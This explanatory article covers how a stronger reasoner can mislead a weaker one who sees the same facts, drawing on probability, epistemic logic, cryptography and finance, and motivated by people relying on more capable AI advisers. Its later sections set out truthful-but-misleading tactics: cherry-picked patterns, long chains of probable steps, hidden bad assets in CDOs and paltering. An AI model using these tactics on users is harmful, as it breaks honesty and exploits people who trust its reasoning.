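# Manipulation through computational advantage when both parties observe the same facts

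## Seeing the same facts without drawing the same conclusions

Two people can observe the same facts and learn different things from them, because one works out more of what the facts imply. For example, a chess master and a beginner see the same board, and a tax lawyer and her client can read the same statute. The master and the lawyer have a computational advantage, which means they can derive more from the shared facts in the time available. Shared facts are those that both people have observed and that each knows the other has observed. Manipulation through computational advantage means using this advantage to steer the other person's beliefs without lying or withholding data. In this section, "persuader" means the stronger reasoner, and "listener" means the weaker one, whose belief is at stake.

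The subject draws on probability theory, epistemic logic (the logic of knowledge and belief) and cryptography. AI safety researchers study it because people may come to depend on advice from systems that reason better than they do. The problem cannot arise in the standard theory of rational belief, which makes that theory an awkward place to start.

### Why argument cannot move an ideal reasoner

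The standard theory treats a belief as a probability, a number between 0 and 1, which evidence raises or lowers. The arithmetic is easiest in odds. The odds on a hypothesis H are the probability that H is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 1/4 is the same as odds of 1 to 3. On learning some evidence E, a reasoner should update like this:

odds after = odds before × P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

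Here P(E | H) means the probability of E if H is true. The fraction, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio, is how many times more probable the evidence is if H is true than if H is false. Say a doctor puts the odds of an infection at 1 to 9, and a test comes back positive for 90% of infected patients and 10% of healthy ones. A positive result has a likelihood ratio of 9, which raises the odds to even. Evidence with a ratio of 1 doesn't change the odds.

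The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) describes a model in which someone knows a statement when it is true in every possible world compatible with her information. In its example, Zoe can't see into a yard where the hen always clucks and the dog, if there is one, never barks. She can rule out every world without a hen, so she knows there is a hen, but she can't tell the world with a dog from the world without one, so she doesn't know whether there is a dog.

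As a side effect, the model credits Zoe with knowing every logical consequence of what she knows, however long the derivation, because each consequence is true in all the worlds she has left open. She also knows every mathematical theorem, since theorems are true in every world. This property is called logical omniscience (Rasmussen, 2015, *Dynamic Epistemic Logic and Logical Omniscience*), and a reasoner who has it is an ideal reasoner. Philosophers have mostly treated omniscience as a local defect of their logics, but Estrup (2025), in *The problem of logical omniscience*, argues that the problem is broader and deeper.

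Probability theory makes the same assumption, because its laws give probability 1 to anything that follows from what the reasoner already accepts. Let F be the shared facts, C any consequence of them, and H any hypothesis that is still open:

1. C follows from F, so P(C | F) = 1.
2. C follows whether or not H is true, so P(C | H, F) and P(C | not H, F) are both 1 as well.
3. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1/1, and hearing C leaves the odds on H unchanged.

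Even an hour-long proof of C would not change the ideal reasoner's beliefs. The reasoner might learn something from the persuader's decision to bring up C, such as what the persuader wants, but that is new evidence about the persuader rather than an effect of the argument.

### Hard to find, easy to check

Actual listeners are bounded reasoners: they have limited computation and miss some consequences of what they know. Factoring shows this very cleanly. Which two primes multiply to 8,051? Someone who divides by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on will succeed at the twenty-third prime, 83, and find that the other factor is 97. Checking the answer takes one multiplication. (Someone else might notice that 8,051 is 90² − 7², which equals 90 − 7 times 90 + 7, and have the answer at once. That person has a small computational advantage.)

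Before doing the divisions, the listener is in a state of logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from known facts rather than about the facts themselves. In this state, an argument can change the listener's beliefs. Suppose the listener knows that 8,051 is a product of two primes and wonders whether the smaller one ends in 3. Since the product ends in 1, the last digits of the smaller and larger primes must be 1 and 1, 3 and 7, 7 and 3, or 9 and 9. With no reason to favor any of these four cases, the listener puts the odds that the smaller prime ends in 3 at 1 to 3. The persuader then truthfully says that one of the primes ends in 7. This is certain if the smaller prime ends in 3 and has a probability of 1/3 otherwise, so the likelihood ratio is 3 and the odds become even.

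The listener's belief doubled from 1/4 to 1/2 even though nobody observed anything new. In this case it moved towards the truth. But the same remark is also true of 1,591, which is 37 times 43, and a listener who took it at face value would move just as far towards a falsehood.

Strictly speaking, assigning the digit a probability of 1/4 violates the laws of probability, because the number already determines the digit. Logical induction, a 2016 method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, is one attempt at rules that allow such assignments.

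Finding the factors of 8,051 takes about a minute longer than checking them. The gap becomes enormous for longer numbers, and much of internet security depends on it. In the encryption system RSA, the public key contains the product of two large primes, and anyone who recovers the primes can reconstruct the private key. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) describes the largest challenge number of this kind that anyone has publicly factored. It has 270 digits, and Weis split it into two 135-digit primes on 19 September 2026 with the help of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that the work took ten days and about 30 GPU-years (a GPU-year is one graphics processor running for a year). Anyone with a laptop can multiply the two primes and confirm the result in well under a second.

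Whether factoring a number is feasible depends on the size of the number, the machine and the date. In March 1999 the Netscape browser shipped with a 512-bit RSA key (about 155 digits) that it trusted to authenticate websites. *I've factored the RSA keys of a Certificate Authority…* (McPherrin, 2026) describes factoring that key for fun on a desktop computer. Websites today use keys of at least 2,048 bits. In November, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that the agents had made attacks on 1,024-bit keys cheaper, but that keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure.

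Even the present size of the advantage is uncertain. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that on 2 December three US government offices announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems now in use. The offices saw no immediate and widespread threat and did not name the systems. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson as "virtually certain" that AI laboratories are holding unpublished results in cryptography. Whether or not he is right, a listener can easily misjudge how large the persuader's advantage is.

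NP is the class of problems whose answers can be checked quickly, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length (polynomial time). Basu and Sabin use the example of Sudoku, where a grid can be hard to fill in but a completed one takes seconds to check. The P versus NP question is whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. It has been open for 55 years, and most computer scientists expect the answer to be no. Neither answer would fully settle whether factoring is hard in practice, because a fast factoring method could exist even if P and NP differ, and a proof that they are equal might yield only methods too slow to use.

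*The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1985) describes NP as a very short conversation between two machines that read the same input. The prover, which has exponential time, writes down a string, and the verifier, which has only polynomial time, checks it. They correspond to a persuader and a listener who have the same facts. This is about the most favourable case for the listener, who can test what the persuader says. Many consequences of shared facts come with no short check. For example, showing that a chess position is lost may require answering every possible defence.

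The asymmetry also suggests a way to relax the assumption of logical omniscience. Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) recommends describing what someone knows by the infinite families of questions she can answer quickly, rather than by individual questions. She can then know a fast way to multiply without knowing a fast way to factor, without contradiction, even if she knows everything that follows from her knowledge about algorithms. There may be no fast factoring method for her to know. One standard objection is that complexity theory describes how difficulty grows as inputs get longer, while any actual listener faces a single number of fixed length.

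### A test for private information

Persuaders often have private information, meaning they know something because they saw what the listener did not. This raises different problems from a computational advantage, where the persuader knows something that a listener with unlimited computation could have derived from what both parties see. For example, knowing the factors of a published number is a computational advantage, while knowing the result of a coin toss behind a screen is private information, because the listener can't derive the result from anything both parties see.

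The person who built the number is a hard case for the test. She picked two primes in secret, multiplied them and published only the product. She knows the factors because she remembers choosing them; she never factored anything and may be bad at arithmetic. The test still counts her knowledge of the factors as a computational advantage, even though most people would call it a secret, because a listener with unlimited computing power could recover the factors from the product alone. The other details of what she did, such as which prime she picked first, remain private.

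This answer seems wrong as an account of how the speaker gained her advantage, but it makes more sense from the listener's position. The listener receives the same two primes, and can check them with the same multiplication, whether the speaker remembered them or ran 30 GPU-years of computation to find them. The test classifies knowledge and doesn't measure the abilities of the people who hold it.

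Under this test, even much of what people encrypt counts as shared information. A message encrypted with a public RSA key is determined by the key and the scrambled text, both of which an eavesdropper can see, so an eavesdropper with unlimited computation could read it. The one-time pad combines the message with a random key of the same length that is never reused. Every message of that length fits the scrambled text equally well, so unlimited computation wouldn't help the eavesdropper. Both messages are equally unreadable in practice, but only the one encrypted with the one-time pad counts as private information.

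The test applies to probabilistic reasoning as well as strict proofs. Shared facts make some hypotheses more probable than others, and working out by how much can take a lot of computation. If two analysts read the same company accounts and only one has the time to model them properly, her better estimate is also a computational advantage.

### Measuring the gap

Classical information theory always puts the persuader's advantage at zero when both parties observe the same facts. Claude Shannon's entropy is the average of log 1/P(x) over the possible outcomes x, and with logarithms to base 2 it measures uncertainty in bits. Only one pair of primes multiplies to 8,051, so once the number is known, that pair has probability 1. Since log 1 is 0, a persuader who reveals the factors conveys zero bits, and the same is true if the number has 600 digits. Someone who announces the product of two primes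 that everybody knows also conveys zero bits, so entropy cannot distinguish factoring, which is hard, from multiplying, which is easy.

Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string, also doesn't account for how long the program takes to run. A program that takes a number and tries every possible divisor is only a few lines long, but on a 600-digit number it would run for longer than the age of the universe.

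Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, point out that both measures give strange results. By these measures, mathematicians gain essentially no information by deriving theorems from axioms, and AlphaZero, which reached superhuman play from the rules of its games without human examples, learned almost nothing. These results follow from the assumption that every observer has unlimited computing power and is therefore an ideal reasoner.

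Goldwasser and colleagues had identified the same assumption in 1985. They noted that existing theories of knowledge gave all participants infinite computing power and treated the unknown as an event that some people had witnessed and others had not. In their account, knowledge is instead relative to the computing resources of whoever receives it, and it concerns objects that are open to everyone. They compare this to physics, where scientists with limited resources try to learn more about nature, which everyone can observe.

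On this account, a message conveys knowledge when it contains the output of a computation that the recipient could not have performed. A hundred random bits contain a hundred bits of information but no knowledge, since the recipient could have produced random bits by flipping coins. The factors of a large published number convey a great deal of knowledge, even though they contain no information in Shannon's sense because the number already determines them.

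The knowledge gained from a conversation can also be measured. For example, a reporter might be deciding whether to phone a police officer about a crime. If the reporter can invent conversations that nobody could tell from the real ones without calling, the officer has nothing to add. If the reporter's chance of producing such a conversation is only 1/4, the officer may convey something, but at most two bits, because 1/4 is 1/2².

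The journal version of *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989) develops the extreme case, the zero-knowledge proof. The obvious way to prove some facts about a large number is to hand over its factors. The paper gives proofs of such facts that convince the verifier but reveal nothing else, so seeing the proof doesn't make any computation much faster for the verifier. A persuader can therefore prove a claim with complete honesty and keep its entire computational advantage.

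More recent measures come from machine learning. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines the usable information that X carries about Y as how much seeing X improves an observer's best prediction of Y, using only prediction methods the observer can run. If the observer can run any method, this is the same as Shannon's measure. With realistic limits, an observer who sees a 600-digit number can predict almost nothing about the middle digits of its smaller prime factor, while an observer who sees the factor knows them all. Getting from the number to the factor takes only computation, so computation can create usable information. A basic theorem, the data processing inequality, rules this out for Shannon's measure. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) applies the idea to comparing neural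 networks, where Shannon's measure would assume unrealistically complex translators.

Finzi and colleagues split what an observer sees into two parts. Among the models the observer has time to run, they take the one that gives the shortest total description of the data. The size of that model is the data's epiplexity, the structure this observer can learn. Whatever the model fails to predict is time-bounded entropy, which is noise to this observer. For example, a pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string. Anyone with the seed can describe the string with a few lines of code and a short number, while a listener without it sees only noise. By the test for private information, this is still a computational advantage, at least when the string is much longer than the seed and the generator is public, because an unlimited listener could try every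 seed.

All of these measure the size of a gap, but not whether the extra knowledge is used to push a listener towards the truth or away from it. Finzi and colleagues also state that epiplexity does not measure whether the structure matters for any particular task. The size of the gap still matters where money is at stake. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) considers a simulator that generates market crises to train a risk model. A learner that sees only the simulated prices may have a lot to discover, while one that also has the simulator's code may have almost nothing left to find. Investors in real markets don't have the code, so those with limited computing power have to discover the mechanism from prices, even where it is partly deterministic. A rival who reads the same public prices and computes more can know more about them without any inside information.

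## Why agreement and no-trade theorems do not protect the weaker reasoner

Two theorems would protect the listener if everyone were an ideal reasoner. One implies that rational people who know each other's opinions can't keep disagreeing, so a persuader couldn't quietly keep a better-founded opinion. The other implies that they won't bet against each other just because one of them knows more, so the persuader couldn't profit from such an opinion either. Versions of the theorems that relax the assumption of ideal reasoning protect the listener much less.

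### The agreement theorem

In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) considered two people who start with the same prior, meaning the same probabilities before they learn anything, and then learn different things. He showed that if their new probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. The probabilities are common knowledge if each person knows the other's, knows that the other knows hers, and so on without end. This is the case when two people tell each other their probabilities and trust each other.

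In Aumann's example, two people know nothing about how biased a coin is. Each tosses it once in private. The first sees heads and gives the next toss a 2/3 chance of heads, while the second sees tails and gives it 1/3. When they announce these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2.

In the proof, each person's information sorts the possible worlds into groups, and she knows only which group the actual world is in. Let C be the smallest set of worlds that is common knowledge between them. C is made up of whole groups from the first person's sorting, and also of whole groups from the second's.

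1. The first person's probability for the event must be the same number, q₁, in every one of her groups inside C. Otherwise it would not be common knowledge.
2. The probability of the event across all of C is a weighted average of her probabilities in those groups, so it is also q₁.
3. The same reasoning with the second person's groups gives q₂. They share a prior, so the event has only one probability across C, and q₁ = q₂.

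Two people can know each other's probabilities for an event and still disagree. Take four equally likely worlds and an event that happens in worlds 1 and 4. Ann can only tell worlds 1 and 2 from worlds 3 and 4, and Bob can only tell world 4 from the rest. In world 1, Ann's probability is 1/2 and Bob's is 1/3, and each knows the other's. They can still differ because Bob can't rule out world 3, where Ann would consider world 4 possible and so wouldn't know his probability.

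The first two steps assume ideal reasoning, since they treat each person's number as the exact probability given everything she has learned. Two people who have observed only the same facts have the same groups as well as the same prior, so their numbers are equal before anyone speaks. The theorem was designed for private information and adds nothing in this case. If two people disagree over shared facts, either their priors differ or at least one of them has miscalculated. Aumann allowed for the second possibility, writing that people who respect each other's acumen may still suspect each other of errors, by which he meant systematic biases rather than arithmetic slips.

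### The no-trade theorem

Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, asked whether a grain trader who receives a private report on the crop should use it to speculate. Their theorem has four main premises:

- The traders are risk-averse.
- Earlier trading has left no deal that would help one trader without hurting another.
- The traders agree on how to interpret any new information, even if their priors differ.
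- It is common knowledge that everyone finds the proposed trade acceptable.

Under these premises, nobody expects to gain from the trade. If the traders are strictly risk-averse, they don't trade at all.

To see why, suppose that everyone accepted a trade, that this was common knowledge in some set of worlds C, and that somebody expected to gain. Before the private reports arrived, the traders could have signed a contract to make this trade if C occurred and to do nothing otherwise. With the contract, all of them would have expected to do at least as well as without it, and one would have expected to do better. That contradicts the premise that earlier trading had left no such deal to be made.

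Milgrom and Stokey give an example that shows how much reasoning this takes. Ann and Bob consider a one-dollar bet, and a clue numbered 1 to 5 bears on who will win. These are the probabilities of each combination:

| Clue | Ann wins | Bob wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

The clue is 3. Ann learns only that it is 3 or 4, which gives her a 2/3 chance of winning. Bob learns only that it is 2 or 3, which gives him a 2/3 chance too. If both act on these chances, they bet. Ann could be more careful and consider what she can infer from Bob's acceptance. But if Bob acted only on his own chances, he would accept whether the clue was 3 or 4, so she learns nothing and still bets.

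Ann has to reason further back. If the clue were 1, Bob would know it and refuse. So if Ann had learned "1 or 2", Bob's acceptance would mean the clue was 2, where she usually loses, and she would refuse. By the same reasoning, Bob would refuse if he had learned "4 or 5". Ann can now see that Bob will accept only if the clue is 3, where the bet is even, so she will decline if she dislikes risk even slightly.

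The no-trade theorem assumes rational expectations, meaning that each trader makes full use of her information and justifiably believes that the others do too. Uneasy Money's *More on Arrow's Explanatory Gap and the Milgrom-Stokey Argument* (2021) objects that this assumes every trader can calculate the equilibrium price. A listener who can't work through five clues in time doesn't meet the assumption, so the theorem doesn't rule out a persuader taking her money.

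### Agreement between bounded reasoners

Cowen and Hanson (2004), in *Are Disagreements Honest?*, argue that the agreement result doesn't require logical omniscience. A listener who can't factor a number can treat each candidate answer as a possible world, even though all but one of these worlds are contradictory. The persuader's calculation then counts as a private observation, and the same proof applies. The theorem therefore holds in principle, but the listener still has to calculate exact probabilities over all those worlds.

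In *For Bayesian Wannabes, Are Disagreements Not About Information?*, Hanson (2003) analyzed disagreements between "Bayesian wannabes", people who would like to reason ideally but can't. A wannabe's estimate is the ideal estimate from her information plus an error, which can vary with the circumstances in almost any way. She only has to correct for the biases she perceives in herself and see a few simple consequences of doing so. Hanson proved that if two wannabes with a common prior agree that they meet these conditions, and still knowingly disagree about some quantity, they must also disagree about the average error of one of them.

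An average error is the same in every possible world, so private information is irrelevant to it, and the disagreement is about computation. *Four Puzzles in Information and Politics* (Hanson, 1998), an earlier version of the work, gives the example of people who estimate the number of jelly beans in a jar from the same photographs. Suppose the persuader says 900 and the listener says 600. Neither can assume that the other saw an extra photograph, so if both keep their estimates, each must think that the other's way of estimating is off on average.

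Hanson's result shows the listener what she is disagreeing about, but not who is right, and he says the average error would be extremely hard to compute exactly. If she accepts that the persuader makes smaller errors, she should move most of the way to its estimate. Cowen and Hanson likewise say that a nearsighted witness to a speeding car should give more weight to what the other witness saw. This is good advice as long as the persuader reports what it believes.

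Aaronson relies on the same condition in *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005). He shows that if two honest people with a common prior take turns announcing their current estimates of a quantity between 0 and 1, then 1/(δε²) messages are enough for them to agree within ε with probability at least 1 − δ, however much either of them knows. For example, they need at most 64 messages to agree within 1/4 with probability 3/4 on the chance that seas will rise by 30 centimetres.

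The proof tracks the average square of their estimates, which rises as the two learn more. As long as they disagree by more than ε with probability at least δ, each message raises this average by more than δε². The average can't exceed 1, so the process must stop within 1/(δε²) messages.

Aaronson also shows how far honest people should defer to each other. If Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5% and Alice replies with 90%, she should expect Bob's next estimate to be 90% on average. An ideal Bob treats her estimate as a summary of everything she knows. A persuader who was willing to lie and could count on such deference would only need to state the estimate it wanted Bob to adopt.

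A ban on lying wouldn't be enough to restore the result, because the persuaders discussed here could still choose which true remarks to make. In Aaronson's model, a rule that both people know in advance fixes each message as a function of what the sender knows. The sender has to report her estimate, even if some other true remark would have more effect.

Aaronson also considered people with limited computation and concluded that complexity is not a major barrier to agreement. However, he assumed that both people can evaluate the disputed quantity, at least approximately, once they have a complete description of the world. Someone who can see a 600-digit number but can't factor it fails this condition, so his conclusion doesn't cover her. Even for people who meet it, the procedure for reaching agreement is impractical, because with ε and δ both at 1/2, it takes more than 2^36,864 steps of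 evaluating the quantity or sampling a possible world.

Agreement also doesn't guarantee accuracy. *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (2021) gives a case in which two people each hold a random bit and want to know whether the bits differ. Each puts the probability at 1/2 whatever her own bit is, so they immediately agree on an estimate that may be highly inaccurate. If they showed each other their bits, they would know the answer. In decision problems, according to *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026), the benefit of agreement decays exponentially with the problem's communication complexity, which is roughly the number of bits the parties must exchange to solve it.

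### Failing to notice what is missing

An ideal reasoner learns from what doesn't happen. *Game Theory Without Partitions, and Applications to Speculation and Consensus* (Geanakoplos 2021, originally from 1989) opens with Sherlock Holmes drawing a conclusion from a dog that did nothing in the night. Most people are more like Watson and tend to miss such inferences. Someone who finds a proof of a statement knows that it is true, but finding no proof isn't enough for her to know that it is false. In the standard model, she would conclude that it is false, reasoning that she would have known if it were true.

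This failure can cost the listener money even when her opponent knows only the starting probabilities. In one of Geanakoplos's examples, there are three possible worlds, A, B and C, with probabilities 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7. A bet pays the listener $1 in world B and costs her $1 in the other two. In world B she can rule out both A and C, so she bets. In world A she can rule out only C. She could infer that she is not in B, because there she would have ruled out A too, but she doesn't notice this. She therefore sees a 3/5 chance of winning, and bets. She makes the same mistake in world C. Because she bets in every world, she loses a seventh of a dollar on average.

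This listener never rules out the actual world, and anything she knows she would also know in every other world she considers possible. Geanakoplos reports Shin's suggestion that these may be the only two conditions we can count on in someone who deduces her knowledge from axioms. They are enough for the agreement theorem, but the example shows that they aren't enough for the no-trade theorem. A listener who reasons carefully by proof could therefore lose money to someone even if the two of them cannot "agree to disagree".

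Geanakoplos also shows that such errors are equivalent to having the wrong prior. Two people can start with the same prior, observe the same facts, and then behave as if their priors had differed. But he finds that some errors are harmless. In another example, the listener ignores bad news, while her opponent sees everything and would bet only when the listener is going to lose. She stays safe because she understands how the opponent chooses when to bet.

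### A bet on a digit of pi

The same understanding can protect a listener from a persuader who has computed more than she has. Suppose the persuader has computed a digit of pi far beyond any the listener could reach, and it is a 4. The listener gives each of the ten digits a probability of 1/10. The definition of pi is public, so the persuader has a computational advantage but no private information.

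The persuader offers her a ticket that pays $10 if the digit is 7. She gives that a probability of 1/10, so the ticket seems worth $1 to her, and 90 cents seems like a bargain. In fact the ticket is worthless. The persuader can repeat this with other digits of pi, always selling tickets on losing values, without saying anything false. It should offer only one ticket per digit, because if it offered tickets on nine of the ten values, she could infer that the tenth is correct.

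The listener's mistake is to value the ticket as if she had come across it by chance. The offer is itself evidence. Let q be her probability that the seller has computed the digit. A seller who has computed it picks one of the nine losing values at random, and one who hasn't picks any of the ten. So:

P(offer on 7 | digit is 7) = (1 − q)/10

P(offer on 7 | digit is not 7) = q/9 + (1 − q)/10

When she updates on the offer, her probability that the digit is 7 falls from 1/10 to (1 − q)/10, and the value of the ticket falls from $1 to $(1 − q). If she thinks the seller has an even chance of knowing the digit (q = 1/2), the ticket is worth 50 cents to her and she should turn it down at 90 cents.

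She should not buy the ticket at any price. Suppose the seller cuts the price to 40 cents. A seller who didn't know the digit would lose 60 cents on average at that price, and so wouldn't offer it. She can therefore infer that the seller knows the digit and that the ticket is worthless. At exactly $1, the ticket is worth its price only if she is certain that the seller doesn't know the digit, and even then she gains nothing. Above $1, she would lose money on average even if the seller didn't know.

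This is Milgrom and Stokey's no-trade theorem with a computation in place of the private report. The listener can protect herself without computing any digits of pi, as long as she remembers that the seller chose the bet and has some idea of what sellers want.

This protection requires her to refuse every trade of this kind, including those from sellers who know no more than she does. She also learns very little about the digit, only that it probably isn't 7. And the argument works only if she has no other reason to trade. A farmer who sells grain futures to insure against a bad harvest may sensibly accept a slightly unfair price.

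### Bad assets in a published structure

Buyers of financial derivatives often have other reasons to trade, such as spreading risk. A derivative is a contract whose payout depends on other assets or events, and its fair price can be hard to compute even when every relevant fact is public. In *Computational Intractability and Asymmetric Information in Financial Derivatives*, Arora, Barak and colleagues give the toy example of a contract that pays $1 million if the Dow Jones index a year from now matches the first five digits of a factor of a published 10,000-digit number. To price it, the buyer would have to factor the number.

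The main result of *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak and colleagues, 2010) concerns ordinary products such as collateralized debt obligations (CDOs). A CDO pools debts such as mortgages and pays its investors out of the repayments. Its safest share loses money only if unusually many of the debts go bad. Economists generally expected such products to help when sellers know more than buyers, because buyers could take the share whose value depends least on what the seller knows. The paper adds limits on computation to this analysis. In its example, which Boing Boing (2009) summarized, a seller builds 1,000 CDOs from 1,000 classes of home mortgages and knows that a few of the classes are bad.

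Everyone can see which classes back which CDO. Buyers can also have correct beliefs about how many classes are bad, but only the seller knows which ones. If the seller spread the bad classes at random, each CDO would get roughly its share, and the safest part of each would be fairly safe. But the seller can concentrate them in a few CDOs instead.

Suppose, for illustration, that each CDO draws on 100 classes and that 50 of the 1,000 classes are bad, so a typical CDO contains five bad ones. Bad classes always default, and the others default independently 10% of the time. The safest share pays in full unless more than 22 of the CDO's 100 classes default. With five bad classes, the safest share fails to pay in full about 0.6% of the time. If the seller puts 20 bad classes into each of 20 CDOs, the safest share of each of those CDOs fails to pay in full about 99% of the time.

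Simple checks wouldn't reveal this, because the seller can still put 100 classes in every CDO and use every class in 100 CDOs. The other 980 CDOs would average 4.7 bad classes instead of 5.

A buyer with unlimited computation could find the pattern by trying every set of 50 classes, of which there are about 10^85, and checking whether any set was heavily concentrated in 20 of the CDOs. The chance that a random assignment would produce a cluster this dense is less than one in a billion. So the public documents would give her strong evidence of tampering and a good idea of which classes the seller privately believed to be bad. But if the seller tampered with only ten CDOs, chance alone would produce many clusters just as dense, and she couldn't tell which one was deliberate even with unlimited computation.

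Actual buyers can't try 10^85 sets, but they might know a faster method. The argument that they don't relies on the densest subgraph problem, which is to find the group of points in a network with the most links among them. A 2010 talk on *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* described pricing some of these derivatives as at least as hard as this problem, which computer scientists believe to be intractable but haven't proved to be. The networks that hide the bad assets have to be hard to search, because a seller gains nothing if only a few contrived networks are. The assumption is therefore not about the worst case, as Healthy Algorithms' *Dense-Subset Break-the-Bank Challenge* notes.

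A buyer could treat the seller's choice of structure as evidence, as the listener did with the pi ticket. But she can't tell which CDOs are the traps, so she has to pay less for all 1,000 of them, and honest sellers lose along with dishonest ones. In a later version of the paper, Arora, Barak and colleagues (2012) conclude that derivatives can amplify the costs of unequal information instead of reducing them. An honest seller could avoid the discount by publishing the list of mortgage classes first and then assigning them to CDOs by public lottery, so that buyers wouldn't have to search for a pattern.

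## How a truthful argument can mislead, and when that is manipulation

The seller of tickets on a digit of pi misleads buyers just by making an offer. A persuader can also mislead with an argument, even if every statement in it is true and the listener checks each one. The persuader can pick true examples that suggest a false rule, or use a long chain of probable steps to reach an improbable conclusion. They can also make a true remark that leads the listener to infer something false, or list good points for one side and leave out everything on the other. Philosophers disagree about whether misleading someone with only true statements counts as manipulation.

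### Patterns that fail late

A whole number can have an odd or even number of prime factors, counting repeats. For example, 12 is 2 × 2 × 3, so it has three, while 10 is 2 × 5, so it has two. Of the numbers from 1 to 20, twelve have an odd number of prime factors and eight have an even number (1 has none, which counts as even). In 1919 the mathematician George Pólya considered whether the odd kind always makes up at least half of the total, however far one counts. From 2 onwards, this holds at every stopping point up to 906,150,256, but it fails at 906,150,257.

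A persuader who knows this can truthfully tell a listener that the pattern holds at a thousand, at a million and at 900 million. The listener can verify every example and find nothing wrong. Random spot checks would hardly help her, because all the failures below a billion lie in one stretch of about 340,000 numbers, and a random stopping point has at most about a 1 in 3,000 chance of landing on one. If she checked the numbers in order at a million per second, she would reach the first failure in 15 minutes.

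Other false patterns can't be detected this way. The Mertens conjecture put a limit on how unbalanced a similar count could get, and extensive computation supported it. Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved it indirectly in 1985, without finding a number at which it fails.

The pattern in the Borwein integrals, which David and Jonathan Borwein presented in 2001, breaks much sooner, but the break is easy to miss. The area under the curve sin(x)/x, from zero to infinity, is π/2. Multiplying the function by sin(x/3)/(x/3) leaves the area at π/2, and so does multiplying the result in turn by the same expression with 5, 7, 9, 11 and then 13 in place of 3. Multiplying by the expression with 15 as well lowers the area by about 2 × 10⁻¹¹. A listener who calculated that area to ten decimal places would think the pattern still held.

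She should ask for a reason why the pattern holds, since more examples may not help. Here, the reason is that the area stays at π/2 as long as 1/3 + 1/5 + 1/7 + ... is less than 1. The sum is about 0.955 after 1/13 and 1.022 after 1/15, so she could also use this rule to predict where the pattern breaks. If the functions include an extra factor of 2cos(x), the limit on the sum rises to 2, and the pattern holds for 56 integrals before it fails. A persuader who knew the rule could show a listener only those 56.

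### Long chains of probable steps

Suppose a genealogist tells a client that she descends from an ancient king through 100 recorded links between parent and child. He says each link is 99% certain, and she checks the records and agrees. If errors in the links are independent, the probability that the whole line is correct is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. The probability that every link so far is correct falls below one half at the 69th link.

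Checking the links one by one doesn't expose the problem, because there may be nothing wrong with any particular link. The client has to ask how likely it is that they all hold together. To be 95% sure of the whole line, she would need to be about 99.95% sure of each link. (She could still descend from the king some other way, so 37% is only the probability that this line is right.)

Multiplying gives the right answer only if the errors are independent. If the main worry is that one forger wrote all the records, the links are either all right or all wrong, and the whole line could be as likely as 99%. At the other extreme, in a lottery with 100 tickets and one winner, the chance that every ticket loses is zero, even though each ticket has a 99% chance of losing.

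The persuader also decides how finely to divide the argument. A listener might reject a claim she considers 37% likely when she hears it as a single step, yet accept it when it is split into 100 steps that she considers 99% likely each. Unlike hiding a false step, this doesn't require the persuader to know of any error.

### Paltering

A chess beginner asks a master whether her position is safe. "You're a rook ahead," he replies. She can confirm this by counting the pieces, but he has seen that her opponent can force checkmate in four moves.

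Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017), in *Artful Paltering*, define paltering as actively using true statements to create a false impression. It works because people expect an answer to be relevant to the question. One of their examples is President Clinton's remark in January 1998 that "there is not a sexual relationship" with Monica Lewinsky. This was literally true, because the relationship had ended months earlier.

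In their main experiment, 80 students each played the owner of some land and negotiated face to face with a buyer who was secretly working for the researchers. The land was worth $36–44 million for ordinary housing and over $60 million for commercial development. The sellers knew the buyer ran a residential development firm, but not that the buyer planned to build commercially. The sellers earned a bonus of 50 cents for every million dollars the final price exceeded $38 million.

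The researchers prompted the sellers to ask about commercial plans. Some buyers told the truth and some lied. The rest paltered, with answers such as "We have only ever developed residential property before." These were the results:

| Buyer's answer | Average price the seller would accept | Sellers who believed the plan was commercial |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | $53.6 million | 92% |
| Palter | $46.5 million | 8% |
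| Lie | $45.2 million | 3% |

Paltering lowered the price about 85% as much as lying did, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant. Before the sellers learned the truth, they trusted the palterers about as much as they trusted the honest buyers. Afterwards, they rated the palterers' honesty at 3.0 out of 7, compared with 2.3 for the liars and 6.0 for the honest buyers.

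In an online version with 98 pairs of real negotiators, the researchers told some buyers to palter and others to be honest. Those told to palter made $1.6 million more when they reached a deal. But 15% of their negotiations failed, compared with 2% in the honest group, and the advantage disappeared when the researchers included the failures.

People also seem more comfortable paltering than lying. In a survey of 184 executives, 52% said they paltered in at least some of their negotiations, while 21% said they lied in at least some. In another experiment, 550 people imagined selling an unreliable car. When the choice was between the truth and a palter, 71% chose to mislead the buyer, compared with 55% when it was between the truth and a lie, even though the lie gave them a better chance of a bonus.

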